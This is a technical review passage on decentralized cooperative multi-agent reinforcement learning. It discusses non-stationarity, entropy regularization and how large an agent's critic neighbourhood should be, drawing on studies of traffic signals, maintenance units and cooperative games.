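Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that simultaneous learning can fail even when there is only one optimum. Three agents estimate an unknown number from separate noisy measurements, and the team is judged on the average of their estimates. Each agent multiplies its measurement by a gain, and the best gain is 6/7 for all three. An agent's best reply is 2 minus two thirds of the sum of the other two agents' gains. If all three start at zero and reply at once, their gains go to 2, −0.67, 2.89 and −1.85, and the swings keep growing. If they take turns, the gains converge. The failure is due to non-stationarity alone, because this task has no poor equilibrium.

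Nekoei and colleagues prove that if one agent at a time learns its best reply while the others stay fixed, the team's return converges. The agents end up with a joint policy that none of them can improve alone. This policy is guaranteed to be the best overall only under extra conditions, such as a concave return. In a network of 25 crossings, each agent would learn only 4% of the time. Each full best reply also needs new data, unlike the updates of HATRPO.

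Their compromise is multi-timescale learning, in which one agent learns fast, the others learn slowly, and the fast role passes to another agent after a set number of steps. This becomes sequential learning when the slow rate is zero and independent learning when the rates are equal. They compared the three on 12 simulated tasks with 2 to 10 agents. Multi-timescale learning raised the average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.534 to 0.599 for independent PPO and from 0.363 to 0.404 for independent Q-learning. The Q-learning version also beat sequential learning on almost all tasks.

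The new method has three settings to tune instead of one, which may explain part of the gain. When both versions of Q-learning had 50 tuning trials, the multi-timescale version won on 7 of 10 tasks. Nekoei and colleagues do not prove that the method converges, and the agents must agree on the schedule in advance. In a large network, having only one fast learner at a time would leave most agents learning slowly. Nekoei and colleagues suggest clustering the agents as future work, and grouping agents that are not neighbours would be an obvious choice.

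### Smoothing away the poor optimum

The entropy of a policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), is largest when all actions are equally likely. If agents receive a bonus for entropy, extreme policies become less attractive, and a landscape with several peaks can be left with one. Zhang and colleagues (2026) add to the average reward J the bonus

ι Σ_i Σ_{s_i} ω_i(s_i) · entropy of π_i(·|s_i)

where ι is the entropy weight and ω_i gives a fixed weight to each of agent i's local states. Each agent can compute the gradient of its own bonus exactly, without messages, and the critics don't change.

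Their theorem requires that every action keeps at least some probability p_min throughout training and that every local state has a weight of at least ω_min. The conditions for their plain algorithm also apply, including the decay of influence with distance. The strong-entropy condition is

ι · ω_min > L

where L is an upper bound on how sharply J curves upwards as the policies change. Under this condition the regularized objective has a single peak, and the gap between the final policy and that peak shrinks geometrically down to an error floor. With suitable shrinking step sizes, the part of the floor due to sampling falls as T^(−1/2) log T. What remains comes from truncating the critics and from their limited features. All these errors are divided by p_min²(ιω_min − L), so with p_min = 0.1 they are multiplied by at least 100 when the bracket is at most 1.

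Unlike the earlier guarantees for the size of the gradient, this one concerns the value of the final policy. But that value includes the entropy bonus, and the two-crossing game shows how much this matters. With the bonus, the crossings are at a stationary point when

3q − 1 = ι ln(p/(1−p))

and the same equation holds with p and q exchanged. Every solution has p = q. The last column of the table shows the reward if, after training, each crossing always picks its more likely plan.

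| Entropy weight ι | Probability of plan a at the peaks | Reward | Reward with the likelier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 or above 0.999 | 0.99 or 2.00 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.33 | 0.998 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.76 | 0.905 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.656 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.88 | 2 |

The poor peak disappears at a weight of about 0.32, where the crossings still earn almost 2. But the theorem's proof requires the objective to be concave everywhere. The entropy of a two-action policy has a second derivative of at most −4 and the reward's upward curvature is 3, so the objective is concave for weights above 0.75. The proof uses a more conservative bound on the entropy's curvature and requires a weight above 1.5. At that weight, the crossings earn less than the 1 they would get from the poor equilibrium.

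The condition is harder to meet with more states. The weights of an agent's local states add up to 1, so with ten states ω_min is at most 0.1 and ι must exceed 10L. Zhang and colleagues call the method a remedy rather than a universal fix because it needs strong entropy.

The entropy bonus does more harm in the hidden-state example. Agent 1 earns the least reward at p = 1/2, where its entropy is highest. For any bonus weight above 8/9, p = 1/2 is the only peak of the combined objective, so the bonus leads learning to the worst policy.

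Smoothing also reduces non-stationarity, because two crossings that make best replies simultaneously no longer swap plans forever. With ι = 2, the best reply to any partner chooses a with probability between 0.38 and 0.73, and this probability settles at 0.6 within a few rounds of simultaneous replies.

### Removing the randomness afterwards

A designer can keep the single peak and recover the reward by taking the most likely action after training or by gradually lowering the weight ι during training. In the two-crossing game, the first method earns 2 for every weight above 0.32. With the second, the peak moves smoothly from 0.6 to 1 as ι falls from 2 to 0, and crossings that follow it end at plan a. Only the second method helps in the hidden-state example, where the two actions are equally likely. Once the weight falls below 8/9, p = 1/2 stops being a peak and noise pushes the agent to one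 side.

Neither method guarantees the best joint policy. In the climbing game, a very high entropy weight favours the pair of actions worth 5, because each is the best choice against a random partner. Slowly lowering the weight then leads to the pair worth 7, not the best pair, worth 11. Plan a succeeds in the two-crossing game because it is also the better choice against a random partner. Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers a fixed weight, so it doesn't apply to the return after the weight has fallen below the threshold.

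*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for any cooperative task with finitely many states, actions and time steps, even if agents see only part of the state. Above some finite entropy weight, exact gradient flow (the limit of very small gradient steps) leads to the same joint policy from every starting policy. An earlier version also covered ordinary noisy gradient steps, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof and now state it as a conjecture.

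The effect of an entropy bonus depends on which entropy it counts. The common maximum-entropy objective also counts entropy in later states, which rewards agents for reaching states with many possible actions. Forkel and colleagues construct a game in which this objective still has two incompatible optima, however heavily entropy is weighted. Their own gradient avoids this problem by leaving out the later entropy, and Zhang and colleagues avoid it by using fixed state weights.

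They tested the method on the cooperative card game Hanabi, which has a top score of 25. The agents learned with independent PPO and then always played their most likely action. With a weight of 0.01, two players trained together scored 24.51, but two from separate training runs scored 15.45. With a weight of 0.05, these scores were 24.48 and 24.45. With five players, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.08 increased the score of separately trained players from 0.32 to 21.27 and reduced the score of players trained together from 24.09 to 23.32. The result is relevant to a network whose operator replaces one controller at a time.

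High entropy achieves this by preventing agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, which is a disadvantage if they need one. If two plans are equally good, the single peak gives both the same probability, and two crossings match only half the time. High entropy also discourages actions that pay off only if a neighbour responds reliably. In one of Forkel and colleagues' games, an agent can pay 8 to show its partner the answer to a question worth 10, or stop and take 1. With enough entropy to remove the competing conventions, the partner answers too randomly for the payment to be worthwhile, so the agent stops. In the card game Yokai, separately trained agents became compatible only at entropy weights so high that they no longer learned to play well.

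## How large a neighbourhood helps

The decay bound limits the error from ignoring distant agents, but it does not account for the extra data and computation that a wider critic needs. Few experiments vary only the radius, and the most complete one uses simulated machines that need maintenance.

### Maintenance units on paths and grids

In this simulation by Zhang and colleagues (2026), each unit is either healthy or not, and at every step it chooses whether to intervene. A healthy unit earns 1 and an intervention costs 0.2. The probability that a unit is healthy at the next step is

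0.05 + 0.03h + 0.01a + 0.05h̄ + 0.75m̄

Here h is 1 if the unit is healthy now, and a is 1 if it intervenes now. Among its neighbours, h̄ is the share that are healthy now, and m̄ is the share that intervened in the previous step.

A unit's own intervention barely helps the unit itself. On a long path, it raises each of two neighbours' chances of being healthy two steps later by 0.375. With the smaller effects that follow, the network gains about 0.8 in reward, while the intervention itself subtracts 0.2. The benefit to other units is an externality, like the one on the ring road. If every unit always intervenes, the average reward is 0.68 per unit, and if none ever does, it is 0.05.

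Zhang and colleagues used paths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 agents and square grids of 9, 16, 36 and 64. Each actor saw only its own state, while its critic received the states within a radius of 0 to 3 hops. The actor's update averaged the critics over the same neighbourhood, so the radius also determined whose rewards an agent took into account. A fixed rule called hashing compressed each neighbourhood to 4 to 512 numbers, or features, and different observations could share a feature. The additive version hashed single observations, and the pairwise version also hashed adjacent pairs.

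Training lasted 3,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per unit in a fresh 300-step test, pooled over four network sizes and three seeds. The hashed critics are pairwise unless marked otherwise.

| Network and critic | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 16 features | 0.057 | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.392 |
| Grid, 8 features | 0.058 | 0.625 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
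| Grid, 16 features, additive | 0.058 | 0.263 | 0.499 | 0.314 |
| Grid, 64 features | 0.058 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Path, full table | 0.057 | 0.369 | 0.173 | 0.057 |
| Grid, full table | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Scores near 0.06 match those of units that never intervene, and scores near 0.68 match those of units that always do. Radius 0 failed in every row because an agent's own reward includes the penalty for intervening and almost none of the benefit. The score of 0.392 equals what units would earn by intervening in about 54% of steps. Its confidence interval of ±0.148 shows that the runs differed widely.

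Radius 1 already captures nearly all the useful information here. On a long path, only about 2.5% of an intervention's benefit reaches units more than one hop away. Yet at radius 3 the critic has to represent seven units instead of three with the same 16 features. Larger radii did as well as radius 1 once the critic had 32 features on paths and 64 on grids, so the noise in distant rewards was not enough to cause the earlier failures.

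Part of this drawback doesn't show up in small networks. With 32 pairwise features, radius 3 succeeded in all three runs on the 3 × 3 grid and failed in all runs on the larger grids. A radius of 3 covers at most nine units in a 3 × 3 grid but up to 25 in an 8 × 8 grid.

The full tables failed for lack of data. On a grid, a neighbourhood has 1,024 possible states at radius 1 and about 67 million at radius 2, and an agent visits at most 3,000 of them in training.

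To show the trade-off, Zhang and colleagues screened five parameter settings for this environment and kept the one in which the better of radii 1 and 2 beat the better of radii 0 and 3 by the most. The rise and fall with radius is therefore partly a result of the selection, and other networks may have a different best radius or none. They tuned each combination of network type, critic and radius separately, so the wide critics did not have to use settings that suit only narrow ones, but the tuning seeds overlapped with the final seeds.

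### Critics limited to the nearest agents

Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, kept the neighbourhood size fixed and varied the number of agents. They modified MADDPG, in which each critic receives the observations and actions of every agent. In their MADDPG-K, each critic receives only those of its own agent and the K nearest others, sorted by distance.

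In Jensen and Goppelsroeder's main cooperative task, N agents must cover N landmarks without colliding. They set K = 2, varied N from 3 to 9, and averaged 10 runs. With three agents, MADDPG and MADDPG-K use information about the same agents, and they performed almost identically. With more agents, MADDPG-K learned faster and reached higher rewards. Its lead was largest at five agents and then shrank, and Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect the full critic to do better once two neighbours provide too little information about the team. In a task with an adversary, they found no significant difference in reward between the methods.

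The full critic's input grows with the number of agents, and each agent has its own critic, so the total computation in the critics' first layers grows with the square of the team size. MADDPG-K limits each critic's input to three agents. It must compute the distance between every pair of agents, but this takes only 990 simple calculations per step for 45 agents. In a timing test with identical networks and hardware, its advantage in seconds per 100 episodes widened beyond 45 agents.

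The tests never varied K, and the scaling runs included no independent learners, so they don't show whether two neighbours are better than none or than four. Jensen and Goppelsroeder present the rewards as learning curves without final scores. Sorting may also explain some of the gain, because it always puts the nearest agent in the same place in the critic's input. In the adversary task, each agent's observation already contains everyone's position, so even the small critic receives the positions of the whole team.

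### One hop for the critic and the policy

*DARL1N* (Wang, Xie and Atanasov, 2022) restricts both the critic and the policy to one hop, which in its tasks usually means agents within a set distance d. If no agent can move further than ε in one step, only agents currently within d + 2ε of a given agent can be its neighbours at the next step. One computer can therefore train one agent while simulating only the few agents around it, which lets many computers share the training.

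The table gives the team's total reward at convergence for the largest teams in four simulated tasks, with the training time in seconds in brackets. MFAC is a mean-field method, and EPC trains on small teams first, then enlarges them.

| Task and agents | DARL1N | EPC | MADDPG | MFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model, 64 | 2,282 (110) | 3,321 (62) | 1,831 (1,996) | 1,751 (2,003) |
| Food collection, 24 | 61 (730) | −2 (8,104) | −364 (2,005) | −362 (2,013) |
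| Grassland, 48 | 210 (5,221) | 205 (15,221) | −612 (1,121) | −608 (1,025) |
| Battle, 48 | −682 (3,110) | −642 (9,210) | −1,321 (7,600) | −1,201 (6,234) |

Full information did help small teams, however. With three agents collecting food, MADDPG, whose critic uses information from every agent, earned a reward of 24 and DARL1N earned 14. With six agents they were about equal. With 12, MADDPG fell to −112 while DARL1N rose to 43, because there were too many agents for MADDPG's critic to handle.

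In the Ising task, each agent has four fixed neighbours and needs only their information, yet EPC earned 46% more reward than DARL1N. When Wang and colleagues trained EPC from scratch, its reward fell to 2,503 and its training time rose to 2,995 seconds. The order of learning therefore mattered more for reward than a local critic did, but the local critic saved a lot of training time.

Wang and colleagues tried to match the methods' hardware by hourly price. DARL1N used machines that cost $0.108 an hour. With one machine for each of 48 agents, it cost $5.18 an hour, compared with $2.23 for MADDPG and $9.18 for EPC's three machines. At these prices, training on Grassland cost about $7.50 with DARL1N and $39 with EPC. MADDPG finished sooner and cost less there, but only because its reward had levelled off at a poor value.

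The case for one hop rests on these experiments, because the theoretical guarantee is very weak. Wang and colleagues bound the error of a one-hop critic by 2r̄γ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is 18, while any two Q-values can differ by at most 20. The experiments used only three training runs per setting and did not include independent learners or any other radius for comparison.

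### Learning from two neighbours

Agents can also limit whom they learn from. Malucelli, Domini and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor-Based Decentralized Training Strategies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, at the University of Bologna, trained four deep Q-learning agents to collect items together. Each agent shared information with its two nearest neighbours in one of three ways:

- averaging network weights;
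- copying one stored step from each neighbour into its own replay store;
- periodically replacing its network with that of its best-performing neighbour, which the paper calls consensus.

Over 50 training episodes, averaging and experience sharing earned about as much reward as a central learner. Independent learning earned less, and consensus earned no more than independent learning. The trained policies then ran with 8, 16 and 32 agents. Independent learners took longer to finish and varied more, while averaging, experience sharing and central training still did well. Each exchange took less than 25 megabytes with up to ten neighbours, and experience sharing needed far less than averaging because a stored step is much smaller than a neural network.

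This is weak evidence about locality, because in a team of four, two neighbours are two thirds of an agent's teammates, and every agent also observed the positions of all three teammates during training. Malucelli and colleagues varied the number of neighbours only when measuring message size. MAPPO performed worst, even below independent learning, but it had very little training data (50 episodes of at most 300 steps), and the paper describes no tuning.

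The printed averaging rule also seems to contain an error. It adds α times the neighbours' average weights to the agent's own weights without first scaling down the agent's own. Agents with identical networks would therefore multiply their weights by 1 + α at every exchange, whereas a true average would leave them unchanged.

### When crossings affect each other

Sharing information doesn't help crossings that don't affect one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study spill-back, which occurs when a queue grows so long that it blocks the crossing upstream. In *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, they argue that without spill-back, independent learning is equivalent to central learning.

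Their proof assumes that each crossing's next state and reward depend only on its own state and action. The central Q-function is then Q_i(s_i,a_i) + Q_j(s_j,a_j), so each crossing can maximize its own term without coordinating. Neither crossing's learning changes the other's transitions or rewards, so there is no non-stationarity either.

The conclusion follows from that assumption, but the absence of spill-back doesn't make the assumption true, because vehicles that leave crossing 2 still arrive at crossing 3, however short the queues are. In the study's simulation, the two crossings are 300 metres apart, or about 22 seconds at 50 kilometres per hour. With γ = 0.99 and five-second steps, discounting reduces the weight of those arrivals by only about 4%.

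On a one-way street without spill-back, a crossing still affects those downstream but not those upstream. Crossing 3 could then learn alone once crossing 2's policy had settled, since its arrivals would follow a steady pattern. Crossing 2 would still need crossing 3's rewards to learn how its own signal affects crossing 3. Independent learning is a good approximation when arrivals hardly depend on the upstream signal, for instance because most vehicles enter from side roads.

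Zhang, Wang and colleagues based their algorithm, DQN-DPUS, on this distinction. It uses a single Q-network for both crossings, with a weight matrix divided into four blocks. Two blocks link each crossing's inputs to its own values, and two link the crossings to each other. The algorithm updates all four blocks during spill-back and only the two within-crossing blocks otherwise. Another passage of the paper states the reverse rule, which the convergence argument uses.

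The tests of DQN-DPUS ran for 800 episodes on the two crossings, at four rates of spill-back. At the highest rate, 0.5, the reward after 600 episodes was about −18,000 for DQN-DPUS, −21,000 for independent deep Q-learning and −22,000 for independent actor-critic learning. At a rate of 0.3, a version that learned from the neighbour's data had a reward of about −18,000 after 400 episodes, compared with −17,000 for DQN-DPUS.

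DQN-DPUS also outperformed independent learners without spill-back, where the paper's own theory predicts that they should eventually do as well. Its advantage there must have another source, possibly prioritized replay, which reuses surprising steps more often and which the independent baseline, a plain deep Q-network, lacked. The paper reports no repeated runs, and a test with two crossings can't show how far spill-back reaches through a network.

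### Where independent learners keep up

Independent learners can match or beat methods that use more information, even when agents affect each other. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif and Atif (2026) had two predators chase two prey on small grids. All agents saw everyone's position, so the comparison isolates the value of learning about a teammate's actions. Each independent learner kept a table over its own five actions, while a central learner kept one table over the pair's 25 joint actions and learned from the summed reward. Both trained for 200,000 episodes, with 10 seeds per setting.

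Central learning did worse for both predators and prey on both grid sizes, and its predators coordinated no more than independent ones. In the standard version, each agent averaged the joint table over its partner's possible actions before choosing its own. When both predators instead took the best joint action, capture time fell by 42% in one setting, the 5 × 5 grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, but it did not improve in any setting on the 8 × 8 grid.

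The results on the two grids differ largely because of how much data the agents had. The 5 × 5 grid has about 280,000 states, and the agents visited nearly all of them many times. The 8 × 8 grid has 11.3 million, and the agents reached about half of them, mostly once or twice, so they had usually never tried the best joint action. On that grid, the rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions determined which method did best. Atif and Atif therefore recommend checking how many states the agents have covered and giving every method the same tie-breaking rule.

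Coordination also adds little in this task, because one predator can catch prey alone. Counting direct neighbours' rewards also helped little in the 196-crossing traffic simulation, raising the return by less than 1%. But in the directed dilemma, one hop of reward sharing was enough to reach the best outcome.

*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) also proves that, in large populations of interchangeable agents, return rises faster when agents can adopt policies passed on by their neighbours than under independent or central versions of the same algorithm. The result covers both tasks that reward agents for acting alike and tasks that reward them for acting differently. It depends on agents being interchangeable, since a policy learned at a crossing with two signal phases cannot be used directly at one with six.

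### Choosing a radius

The evidence suggests starting with one hop and widening the neighbourhood only for a specific reason. The main consideration is coupling strength, which is how much an agent's action changes the rewards of agents at each distance. A designer can measure it in a simulator by freezing all policies, changing one crossing's signal, and comparing rewards at one hop, two hops and so on. Weak effects take many trials to detect. If the reward changes by 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the change equals two standard errors only after about 800 independent trials of each signal setting.

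Liang and colleagues find a similar data requirement when agents learn which neighbouring variables matter. The number of samples their guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the signal's strength, so a signal half as strong requires four times as many. The agents can reuse the result throughout training, so they need to collect these samples only once for each training environment.

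The useful radius also depends on how quickly the effects of past traffic fade. At a quiet crossing, ten extra vehicles clear within a cycle or two and have little effect on distant crossings. Near saturation, the same ten vehicles may stay in the queues for many minutes, and spill-back carries their effect upstream as well. The useful radius may therefore be larger in the rush hour, and a designer who measures coupling only in light traffic may choose too small a neighbourhood.

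Model capacity and the sample budget limit how much of that radius an agent can use. The number of agents grows quickly with the radius, especially on a grid, and the critic needs enough features and data for all of them. If a wider radius does worse, a designer can find out whether the distant information is useless or the learner was too small to use it by enlarging the critic and training for longer. In the maintenance study, a designer who stopped at 16 features would have wrongly concluded that radius 3 is harmful in itself.

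Link delay mainly limits the neighbourhood an agent uses when acting. A critic learns from stored records, so it can wait for data from three hops away, but a policy has to act on whatever has arrived. The critic's radius can therefore reasonably be larger than the policy's. For crossings 22 seconds apart by car, a message one second old is nearly as good as a fresh one, but for a vehicle in a platoon it is ten steps out of date. Delay may also partly explain why fingerprints alone beat fuller messages in the platoon tests.

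These conditions come entirely from simulations, mostly with small teams. A stronger test would compare radii 0, 1 and 2 on the same large network, with equal tuning for each. It would also need enough seeds to detect gains of a few percent, and three are usually too few.
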